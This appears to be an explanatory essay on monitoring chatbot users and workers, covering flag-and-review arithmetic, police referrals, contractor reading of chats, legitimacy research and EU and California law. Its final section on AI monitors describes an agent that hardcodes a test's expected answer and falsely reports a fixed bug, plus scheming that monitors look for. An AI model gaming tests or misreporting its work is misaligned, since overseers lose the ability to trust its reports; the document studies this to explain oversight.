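If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, and both software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent without showing them the conversation. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found this process had missed cases.

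### Why most flagged conversations are harmless

Very few users are planning violence, so even accurate software will mostly flag harmless people, as with the Chicago phone calls in Felten's example. In an invented example, 100 out of 100 million conversations are dangerous. The software catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the harmless ones.

- Dangerous conversations flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
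- Harmless conversations flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flagged conversations that are dangerous: 90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

Reviewers would therefore read about 10,090 conversations to find 90 dangerous ones, and would never see the other ten. A flag would still raise the chance that a conversation is dangerous from one in a million to about one in 112. But a company that banned or reported everyone the software flagged would be wrong about 111 times for each time it was right.

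Human review protects those 10,000 harmless users from being banned or reported because of a program's guess, but it also means that a stranger reads what they wrote. Users who mainly fear being misread would want the review, but those more worried about being judged might prefer to lose their accounts. If only human readers intrude on privacy, the other 99,989,910 conversations stay private, and the whole loss falls on users who happened to resemble somebody dangerous.

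The company can reduce the number of harmless conversations that people read by making the software harder to trigger, but it will then miss more of the dangerous ones. These settings, again invented, show the pattern:

| Software setting | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 97 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| As above | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
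| Strict | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |

Even at the strict setting, about 17 of every 18 people whose conversations a reviewer reads are harmless.

A second program could read the flagged conversations before any person does. If it dismissed 90% of the harmless ones and 10% of the dangerous ones, reviewers would have 1,081 left to read, 81 of them dangerous. This would catch more dangerous conversations than the strict setting, with about the same loss of privacy. But a program would decide whether the three chapters were really a novel, and nobody would check the nine dangerous conversations it had dismissed.

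Some responses don't require a person to read the chat. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. If ChatGPT ended all 10,090 chats in the example, no reviewer would see anyone's words and a novelist would lose only a chat, but the 90 dangerous users would also lose very little.

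OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their "reason for asking". A rule like this doesn't require monitoring users or guessing their intentions, but it means that historians and others with good reasons to ask also get less detail.

### Reviewers who cannot keep up

At five minutes each, reading the 10,090 conversations in the example would take about 840 hours, which five or six full-time reviewers could manage in a month. If all 100 million conversations took place on one day, the company would need 105 people reading for eight hours to finish that day. At the sensitive setting, it would need more than a thousand.

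The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and "cannot keep up with the disturbing content". Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living". Her experience as a reviewer fits what people fear about human monitoring.

Delay undermines the case for human review. If a reviewer reads a conversation a week after the user has acted on it, the review intrudes on the user without protecting anyone, however well the reviewer understands the conversation. A company with too few reviewers can hire more people, which means more strangers reading private conversations, or let software dismiss more flags unread. If it leaves the queue as it is, reviewers still intrude on users' privacy, but much of the benefit is lost.

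Adler's analysis suggests that more flags would not have been enough to help Brooks. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent him, so software could detect the problem, yet ChatGPT kept sending such messages for weeks.

### A flagged account that nobody reported

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An investigation found that the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had flagged the account but had not referred it to the police. In September the provincial government sued the company in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

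If the province is right, the failure came after detection, in deciding how to respond to the flag. Whether calling the police would have prevented the shooting also depends on what they would have done with the information.

Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Anyone who reads those threats today knows what followed, while a reviewer at the time would have seen one alarming account among many, most of whose owners would never hurt anyone. The sensible question is what would happen if the company reported every account that looked equally alarming. The invented example can be extended to show this, with two thresholds for referring the 10,090 flagged conversations to the police:

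| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users referred | 63 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Harmless users referred | 100 of 10,000 | 500 of 10,000 |
| Total referrals | 163 | 581 |
| Share of referrals that are dangerous | 39% | 14% |

Under the low threshold, police receive referrals for 18 more dangerous people and 400 more harmless ones. Many people would accept that trade to prevent a school shooting. It looks worse if police arrest the people referred to them than if they talk to them at the door. More referrals could also overwhelm the police, as flags can overwhelm reviewers, and each of the 81 dangerous cases would then get less attention.

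OpenAI published its flexible criteria eleven weeks after the shooting. The criteria allow the company to report a user who has made threats without naming a time or place, but they do not specify how many harmless users it is willing to report for each dangerous one.

### What the referral figures show

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had referred users to the police or other authorities more than 200 times between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country or type of threat. It also did not say how many arrests or charges followed. With more than 900 million users, 200 referrals is roughly one for every 4.5 million users. The count alone does not show whether the company refers only the clearest cases or misses many.

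OpenAI says that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to news reports about a cyberstalking case in Florida and a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian authorities accused the farmer of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held him for 54 days, and he was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

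Based on those dates, he was arrested around 20 June. The referral therefore came before the quarter the figure covers, so he is probably not one of the 200.

The farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked context that OpenAI's reviewers would have had. The replies could show that the exchange was a role-play, or that ChatGPT had encouraged ideas the farmer would otherwise have dropped, as it encouraged Brooks's delusions. They could also show that he ignored its repeated attempts to dissuade him. Human review before a referral protects people from having their words taken out of context only if the police receive the context too.

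The company reports far more users over child abuse than over violence. Between January and June 2026 it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. This is about 700 a day, compared with two or three violence referrals. The gap in the number of people is smaller, because one user or one file can lead to several reports. The center reviews the reports and forwards them to the police, as OpenAI explained in an earlier report on child safety. Violence referrals also require more interpretation, because a question about stabbing is usually legal, while a known image of child abuse is illegal whatever the surrounding conversation.

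Police also request user data from OpenAI. In the same six months, the company received 146 government requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other data such as account details, and 28 emergency requests. Few people are affected, but the requests confirm Balkin's and Schneier's point about storage, since a person can later read a conversation that was never flagged.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular statistics. Four numbers would make the referral figure much more useful: how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those a person read, how many the reviewers dismissed, and how many referrals the police judged credible. The first three would show how much private conversation the company exposes to find each case. The fourth would give some idea of how often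 it refers harmless people to the police. None would show how many dangerous users it missed, which becomes known mainly after an attack.

### Contractors who read to improve the model

People also read ChatGPT conversations to help train the chatbot, separately from safety review. In September 2026 Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the chatbot's replies. In this work, known internally as Project Lily, the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human, among other things.

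| | Safety review | Project Lily |
|---|---|---|
| Why a person reads | Software has flagged possible harm | To rate the chatbot's reply |
| Who reads | Trained reviewers, then investigators | Hundreds of contractors |
| What the reader judges | The user's behaviour | The chatbot's answer |
| Possible result for the user | Dismissal of the flag, a ban, an alert or a referral | None reported |

Project Lily hardly counts as monitoring, since nobody is checking on the user. But it can expose just as much, even when the user has written nothing alarming. Someone who never mentions violence has little to fear from safety review, but a Project Lily contractor may still read about her divorce.

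The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs a program called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. OpenAI says the filter can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. Even after a filter deletes names and phone numbers, other details can identify a user, such as a remark that they are the only dentist on a small island.

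Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. When Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it told users that humans might read their chats, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the story appeared. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human readers for the chats of users who switch on a setting, and Google displays a line in its Gemini chatbot about human review of some saved chats.

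What users believe about who reads their messages affects what they write. In the virtual-interviewer experiment by Gratch and colleagues, participants who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged, even when an operator was listening. Users who wrongly think that only software reads their messages may confide things they would have kept from a contractor. A clear warning would let them decide what to share, but it would make some of them more guarded, including people who have nobody else to ask about an illness or a debt.

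In Europe, OpenAI may be legally required to warn users. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a company must inform people before it transfers their data, even if the recipient cannot identify them. Constantin interprets this to mean that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations, even if it later removed their names.

### What users think is appropriate

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and participants rated them as more sensitive than emails or social media posts. On average, participants doubted that their conversations would stay private, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal questions. Using the service is therefore poor evidence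 that people accept what happens to their data, just as staying in a monitored job is poor evidence that workers accept the monitoring.

The researchers tested what makes sharing acceptable by showing each participant 30 short scenarios in which somebody received the participant's ChatGPT conversations. They randomly varied seven features of the scenarios, including the recipient, the purpose, and whether the participant had consented. Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, for a total of 9,000 judgements on each question.

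Informed consent, anonymity, and the removal of identifying details each made sharing conversations more acceptable. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. The purposes also included fighting terrorism and improving people's experience of AI, which resemble the aims of safety review and of Project Lily.

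This contrasts sharply with the German survey by Geierhaas and colleagues, in which approval of a scan depended heavily on the crime it targeted. The German respondents judged a search that would lead to an investigation only if it found something suspicious, while the Americans judged the handing over of conversations to an outsider. People may object so strongly to handing over conversations that a good purpose does little to help. Tran and colleagues suggest something similar, but add that their scenarios may have missed the distinctions that matter to users. The scenarios didn't distinguish between a person and a program reading the conversations, so the survey can't show which one users would mind more.

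Project Lily could offer all three safeguards. OpenAI can ask for consent in advance, contractors can rate replies without knowing who wrote the prompts, and the company can leave out conversations too personal to clean up. If users' objections follow the pattern in the survey, OpenAI could meet many of them without giving up human ratings.

Safety review is harder to fit to the same preferences. People planning violence would refuse consent if they had the choice, and the police can do little with an anonymous threat. But a first reviewer could assess a conversation without seeing the user's name. Only investigators would learn it, after deciding that the case was serious. In the invented example, reviewers would still read the conversations of about 10,000 harmless users, but they would not know who most of those users were. OpenAI says that it limits reviewers' access to user information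 but does not specify whether that includes names.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Companies also want to know how people use their chatbots in general, and they may be able to learn this without having people read conversations. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, which Tran and colleagues describe as using a layer of AI assistants to observe patterns in user data indirectly. One model extracts the topic of each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and a model then describes each group. Analysts see the descriptions and group sizes, but Clio leaves out small groups because they could identify someone. Anthropic has since used Clio for research on how people use its chatbot, Claude, including a 2025 study of the work tasks they bring to it.

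An analyst using such a system might learn that 40,000 conversations last month concerned job interviews and 3,000 concerned revenge on a former employer. Kerr counts what a scan exposes to human observation, and by that measure these totals reveal almost nothing about any one user. Software must still interpret every conversation included, so the system would not satisfy someone who objects to the scan itself. Users' privacy also depends on how the summaries are written, since one that repeated an unusual detail could identify someone.

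Aggregate analysis is well suited to finding problems that nobody has thought to look for. It could have grouped together conversations in which users believed they had made world-changing discoveries, drawing attention to cases like Brooks's without anyone reading his messages. It could also show a safety team which kinds of harmless conversations its filter keeps flagging, such as those of crime novelists, so that engineers could correct the filter and reviewers would read fewer of these conversations.

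The system can't replace the reviewers, because dangerous conversations are rare and it is designed to hide rare conversations. The 100 dangerous conversations in the example would either fall below the minimum group size or be absorbed into a much larger group about anger at work. Somebody would still have to find the one user who was serious in order to warn the manager.

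## From public acceptance to legitimate monitoring

If a survey found that nine in ten ChatGPT users were content for OpenAI's staff to read flagged conversations, it would be measuring perceived legitimacy. Whether the company actually has the right to read them is a question of normative legitimacy, and a monitor can have either kind without the other.

### An accepted system and a justified one

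Suppose a call centre scores its agents' tone with untested software that marks down regional accents, and managers use the scores to choose whom to dismiss. The centre tells its agents that it uses the scores only for coaching and has tested the software on every accent, and most of them accept the scoring. Their acceptance will probably collapse when they find out the truth, but the system was just as bad while they accepted it.

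Suppose a hospital's software logs every withdrawal from its opioid cabinet and compares the log with prescriptions. The nurses resent this as a sign of distrust. But somebody has been stealing the drugs, which leaves patients in pain, and the hospital has been unable to identify the thief from weekly stock counts. The log records only withdrawals, and a nurse can explain a mismatch to the pharmacist before anyone acts on it. Most people would probably say the hospital is entitled to keep the log even if a majority of its nurses would vote against it.

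These verdicts depend on how much the purpose matters, whether the monitoring achieves it, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether people can challenge mistakes. People weigh these standards differently, but an employer can't use a staff survey to show that it meets them.

Research on legitimacy often combines the two ideas. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, describe legitimate decisions as ones that fit our values and inspire willing compliance. The call centre's scoring inspires willing compliance but doesn't fit our values. Their experiment measures only what people consider legitimate, and they warn that popular legitimacy should not be the only test of a safeguard.

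### The argument from acceptance

People who cite surveys to defend a monitoring system usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Most people affected by the monitoring accept it.
2. If most people affected by monitoring accept it, the monitor has the right to carry it out.
3. So the monitor has the right to carry it out.

The call centre is a counterexample to the second premise. A defender could repair the premise by counting acceptance only when people know what the monitoring involves, can refuse it, and have not simply grown used to it. But much of the evidence of acceptance fails at least one of these conditions.

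Many people are uninformed about monitoring, and some workers don't even know whether their employer monitors them. Nobody can meaningfully accept monitoring they have never heard of. Many others can't refuse monitoring, so staying in their jobs is weak evidence of consent.

Acceptance that comes from habit is harder to assess. Europeans and Americans accepted AI-enhanced traffic cameras less readily than conventional ones. If they accept both equally in twenty years, they may have learned that the AI cameras make few mistakes, or they may just have stopped noticing them. If habit alone could justify monitoring, a government could acquire the right to monitor people by installing cameras without asking and waiting. But familiarity can also inform people's opinions, because someone who has lived with a system knows more about its faults than someone who has read three sentences about it. Researchers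 could distinguish habit from informed acceptance by asking people what they have learned about the cameras since they were installed.

With these repairs, the argument depends on what people would accept if they were informed and free to refuse. Waldman and Martin quote a similar test from the philosopher James Bohman, for whom deliberative democracy depends on decisions that everyone could accept or could not reasonably reject. A survey can't directly measure whether monitoring passes such a test. Whether an agent could reasonably reject tone scoring depends on whether the scores are accurate, what they are for and what happens when they are wrong. Acceptance can be evidence that monitoring meets such standards, but it doesn't replace them.

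### Why acceptance still matters

Defenders of the argument can reply that a monitor nobody accepts will not work for long. Waldman and Martin cite the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people comply with decisions that go against them if they consider the process fair. Authorities that can't rely on this have to force people to cooperate, and may meet the kind of resistance Schlund and Zitek found.

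Resistance can also weaken the justification for monitoring. If the nurses begin withdrawing drugs under one another's names, the hospital can no longer tell from its log who took what. It would be intruding on its staff without protecting its patients. But resistance doesn't always count against monitoring, since tax evaders have an obvious reason to resist audits.

Another reply is that a democratic government has to answer to its citizens. If most citizens reject a surveillance programme after a full public debate, officials should not continue it just because they think they know better. This reply is strong when the police or tax authorities do the monitoring, because they claim to act for the public. However, the public also includes people who are not being monitored. Taxpayers may dislike being audited and still vote for parties that promise to catch tax evaders.

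Employers have no electorate, so the closest equivalents to electoral control are employment law, which the public controls indirectly, and collective agreements, which workers negotiate. An employer whose staff reject its monitoring should therefore have to explain why it is necessary, but their rejection does not by itself prove the monitoring illegitimate.

### Experiments on the legitimacy of automated decisions

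Most experiments on safeguards concern decisions rather than monitoring. Participants judge how somebody distributes money or grants parole, but are not monitored themselves. The results are therefore more relevant to the judging and acting stages of monitoring than to data collection.

*Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) argues that algorithms in government challenge three types of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens have a say, throughput legitimacy on whether the process is fair and open, and output legitimacy on whether the results are good.

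Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich measured all three in a 2020 experiment that Waldman and Martin cite. Each of the 572 participants, from a German online panel, read about one of three ways to set the EU's annual budget: politicians decided alone, an algorithm decided, or politicians passed an algorithm's proposals. The figures below are differences from politicians deciding alone, on five-point scales.

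| Perceived legitimacy | Algorithm alone | Algorithm proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input: people like me can influence the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput: the process is fair and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| Output: the decision will achieve its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Output: I accept the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 |

When the algorithm decided alone, it scored worse than politicians on every measure. When politicians had the final say, only the loss of input legitimacy was statistically significant. Keeping politicians in charge therefore preserved the sense that the process was fair, but participants still thought citizens had less influence than when politicians decided without the algorithm. Even then, politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 for input. The panel consisted of unpaid volunteers and was not representative, so the differences between arrangements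 are more informative than the averages.

Waldman and Martin varied the safeguards in more detail. In their experiment, 294 Americans each rated 30 short descriptions of government decisions made by computer program, and another 305 rated similar decisions made by people. The decisions ranged from which potholes to fix to who would get parole. Participants used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how much they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

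| Who decides | Safeguard described | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Program | None | −26.4 |
| Program | The organization tells citizens that a program decides | −3.9 |
| Program | The organization hires a professional to oversee the decision | +8.9 |
| People | None | −8.7 |

A program with an overseer scored higher than human decision-makers. The comparison favors the program, because the descriptions of human decisions did not mention an overseer.

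The overseer mattered most for decisions with serious consequences. Compared with notice alone, an overseer added 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols and 13 for health services, but made no detectable difference for potholes. Police patrols are the closest case to monitoring, because the program was deciding which neighbourhoods officers would watch. But participants were judging where to send the police, not what the police could do when they arrived.

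Each description also gave the share of decisions that were wrong, from 10% to 50%. Every additional ten percentage points of error lowered legitimacy by 10.8 points for a program and 14.8 points for a human decision-maker, so participants judged human mistakes more harshly.

These results can be combined to show how much an overseer was worth to participants. In the statistical model, an overseer added 11.1 points compared with notice, and notice added 23.0 points compared with no safeguard:

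(11.1 + 23.0) / 10.8 ≈ 3.2 steps of ten percentage points.

Participants would therefore rate an overseen program that was wrong 40% of the time about as legitimate as a program that was wrong 10% of the time but had no overseer and gave no notice. They had no reason to think the overseer reduced the errors, because the description gave the error rate separately and did not say what the overseer did.

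Using information from people's online browsing, instead of data collected for the decision, also lowered scores by 8.3 points for programs and 22.8 for human decision-makers. This fits Raveendhran and Fast's finding that people particularly dislike having a person look through data about them. Waldman and Martin suggest another explanation, that participants doubted whether people could analyse so much varied information.

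Neither experiment offered participants an explanation or an appeal. Waldman and Martin note that some researchers expect an algorithm's decisions to seem more legitimate when the organization gives reasons for them, while others suggest they may seem more legitimate because nobody can question the system. Tyler's work suggests that appeals should help, because people care about having a chance to be heard.

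Safeguards may also work differently for companies than for governments. In a companion study of firms' decisions, Martin and Waldman found that notices and published impact statements did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. An employer therefore can't assume that telling staff about an algorithm will reassure them as much as it reassured people judging a government.

Adding a person to monitoring can also intrude on privacy, because the reviewer may have to read private material, a problem that doesn't arise in fixing potholes. If an employee objects to the company recording her at all, having a person check her dismissal doesn't address that objection.

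### European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions, such as dismissal, that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

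The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR leaves a gap, because an employer might claim that a manager who approves every score has made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But Article 22 applies to decisions, so a program can score every call without breaching it if a person really decides how to use the scores. Other parts of the GDPR limit what data an employer can collect.

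Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre therefore can't use software to judge from an employee's voice whether she is angry. An employer might argue that its software measures politeness rather than emotion, and whether the ban applies would then depend on how the software works.

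Article 14 of the act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The act's high-risk category includes software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Article 26 requires employers who use such software to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

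These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The ban on emotion recognition at work still applies.

### California's 2026 laws

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), one, SB 951, concerns notices of mass layoffs caused by AI. The other three concern monitoring or decisions based on it.

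| Law | Main rule | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee | 1 July 2027 |
| AB 1883 | An employer may not use AI surveillance to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems | 1 January 2027 |
| AB 1331 | An employer may not use surveillance tools to monitor employees in workplace bathrooms | 1 January 2027 |

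The January dates follow from California's usual rule that new laws take effect at the start of the next year. The law firm Wiley explains this rule in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) sets out what an employer must do if it relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone:

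1. It must have a person corroborate the system's output.
2. If that person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
3. When the employer tells the employee about the decision, it must also give her a written notice. The notice says that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision, and names a person she can contact.
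4. If she asks, the employer must describe the data about her that the system used.

The employee has no right under this law to give her side before the decision or to appeal it afterward. But in a lawsuit or official proceeding, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation, which may not deter a large company, although a court can also order other remedies.

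Legislators removed provisions from an earlier draft that would have given workers a copy of twelve months of their data and let them sue for damages. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" in much of the text and dropped most references to "deactivation", the term platforms use for removing a driver or courier. These changes suggest that the law has a narrower reach, although it still defines employment broadly.

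Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" even for the most harmless tools and to restrictions he considered too broad. SB 947 avoids much of this by requiring notice only after an automated system has played the main part in disciplining or dismissing someone.

AB 1883 limits monitoring itself, but it treats software and people differently. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) defines a surveillance tool as one that collects data "by means other than direct observation by a person", so a supervisor may listen to an agent and decide that she sounds resentful, but an AI system may not. In its analysis of an earlier version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called inferring emotions and similar practices "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable".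 This is an argument about normative legitimacy, and legislators did not base the distinction on how many workers accept such software. The argument supports the ban whether or not workers mind the software, but a supervisor's guesses about people's moods can be unreliable too.

AB 1331 is also narrower than its sponsors first proposed. Earlier versions covered other areas reserved for employees and gave workers rights over tracking devices when off duty. The enacted law covers only bathrooms, and lets employers check when a device enters and leaves one (CalMatters, *AB 1331*, 2026).

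In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new laws a breakthrough but said there was "much more to be done". California employers can still time every call and log every keystroke if they avoid inferring emotions and have a person check any dismissal.

Under SB 947, workers' agreement matters only when it is part of a union contract. The contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. An individual employee cannot waive the law by signing a consent form.

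### Whether human overseers earn the trust people place in them

Many of these rules assume that a person can catch a program's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

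Suppose a program decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. An overseer reverses 30 of the wrong decisions, but also reverses 5% of the 900 correct ones, which is 45. The number of errors rises from 100 to 115, whereas it would have stayed at 100 if she had approved every decision. Even an overseer who corrects most of the program's mistakes can do harm if she reverses too many correct decisions.

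Overseers may also lack the time to do better. Green says in a University of Michigan news item (*Green*, Hindi, 2025) that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. An employer that installs software to save managers' time has little reason to let them spend that time on reviews.

Waldman and Martin's results make the second flaw Green identifies more worrying. Their participants rated a program as much more legitimate when it had an overseer, even though they knew how often the program was wrong and knew almost nothing about what the overseer did. A government could therefore make a bad system seem legitimate by hiring someone to oversee it, which would cost far less than fixing it.

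SB 947 is open to the same criticism because the reviewer may corroborate a score using the data that produced it. If a program marks down an agent for interrupting customers, a reviewer can find the two interruptions in the call log and confirm the score without learning that one of them stopped a customer from reading out a card number. The agent would then receive a notice saying that a person had reviewed and corroborated the result. She might trust the decision more as a result, even though the reviewer never learned that she had a good reason for one of the interruptions.

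One reply is that review can be worthwhile despite adding errors if overseers can only prevent punishments. The review required by SB 947 applies to decisions to discipline or dismiss, so a reviewer can spare an employee but cannot punish one whom the software cleared. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 dismissals, 100 of them undeserved, and the reviewer makes the same choices as the benefits overseer. Thirty people are spared an undeserved dismissal, and 45 others keep jobs they arguably deserved to lose. Anyone who thinks wrongly dismissing someone is more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly keeping someone should welcome the review, even though it increases the total number of errors.

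Overseers can also be useful because they have information the program lacks. A reviewer who sees only the agent's score is unlikely to improve on it, but one who listens to the call or asks the agent about it may learn about the card number. This is a reason to give people a right to be heard before the decision, which SB 947 does not provide. It is a weaker reason to have a person approve thousands of scores a day.

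Other defenders of human oversight would say that poor reviewing is a reason to improve it. Employers could give reviewers fewer cases, the authority to disagree, and protection from managers who want quick approvals. Employers could also slip cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch five of 50, the employer should not tell its staff that human review protects them.

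Green would probably welcome such tests, because he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of human oversight works, rather than simply remove the overseers. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it. This combines both kinds of legitimacy, since the agency has to give good reasons and the people affected have to find them convincing. It would be slower than hiring an overseer, and voters could still approve a system that treats a minority unfairly.

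His proposal is for governments, and private employers have no public to consult. A works council or union could play a similar role if it saw the test results before the software was introduced and could reject it. Most American workers have neither, so their employers would still decide, within legal limits.

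## AI systems that oversee other AI systems

Human overseers often lack the time to check even one program's decisions, and AI agents give them far more to check. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. Developers increasingly have other models check what agents do.

### What a monitoring model reads and reports

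Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a calculation that fails a test. The agent writes code that always returns the number the test expects, runs the test, and replies that it has fixed the bug. The reply and the test result look fine. The trick is visible in the code, but it may be easier to spot in the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

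According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents received the whole conversation earlier in 2026, including messages from the user and the developer, the agent's chain of thought, each command the agent gave to other software, and each result. People saw only the interactions that looked like a problem, so the system was a form of flag and review.

OpenAI's monitor went through tens of millions of agent runs in about five months, according to AINews. Reading even ten million runs, at ten minutes each, would have taken about 2,000 full-time staff the whole period. The monitor sent people about 1,000 conversations with alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day. Many of these came from staff who were provoking bad behaviour to test the system. No conversation received the highest rating, which OpenAI reserves for rare problems such as coherent scheming.

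A single run can also be too long for a person to review. In 2025 OpenAI called it impractical, if not impossible, for someone to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. An agent can also delete a database before anyone reads the log. AINews reports that OpenAI eventually wants its monitor to assess actions before agents carry them out. Requiring a person to approve every action would make most agents too slow to be useful.

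By October 2026 OpenAI had divided AI oversight into layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. An activation probe is a small program that checks the numbers a model computes internally for signs of a particular behaviour. Because two kinds of investigation come before the human response, software seems to do some of the judging as well as the analysis. In ChatGPT's safety review, by contrast, a person decides whether a flag was justified.

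### An agent's log is also a record of its users

Suppose the call centre uses an AI agent to answer emails. A customer writes that she has fallen behind on her payments because of cancer treatment, and the agent looks up her account and her earlier messages. A monitor that checks the agent for mistakes will also process the details of her illness and debts. It may even process emails from her sister, who once wrote on her behalf and has never used the agent.

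The users of OpenAI's internal coding agents were mostly its own staff, so the logs also included what employees asked for help with. Any employer with such logs could use them to find out who needs the most help. Doing so isn't necessary for overseeing the agents, and it would turn oversight of software into evaluative monitoring of people.

Hiding users' words from reviewers would protect privacy but make the agent harder to judge. In one case IT Brief UK describes, the wording of a developer's instructions had encouraged the agent's behaviour. After OpenAI rewrote the instructions, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. A reviewer who saw only the agent's actions would probably have blamed only the model. The crowdworkers studied by van Zoonen and colleagues faced the same conflict between fairness and privacy. A company could reduce the conflict by showing reviewers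 the agent's actions first and releasing the user's messages only when a reviewer needs them.

### Which human reactions apply to an AI

Nobody has shown that an AI agent has a private life to intrude on, and whether an AI system could have interests that monitoring harms is an open question. The clear intrusion is on the people whose information is in its logs, and the earlier arguments apply to them unchanged. If storing a customer's data is enough to intrude on her privacy, she loses some as soon as the log is saved, but if only human readers intrude, she loses none until an alert brings in a reviewer.

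Fear of being judged depends on caring what somebody thinks. Raveendhran and Fast measured this fear by asking people how worried they would be. A model's answer to the same question would be poor evidence of fear, because its training text contains many descriptions of such worries. Researchers can instead test whether a model's output changes when its prompt names a different watcher.

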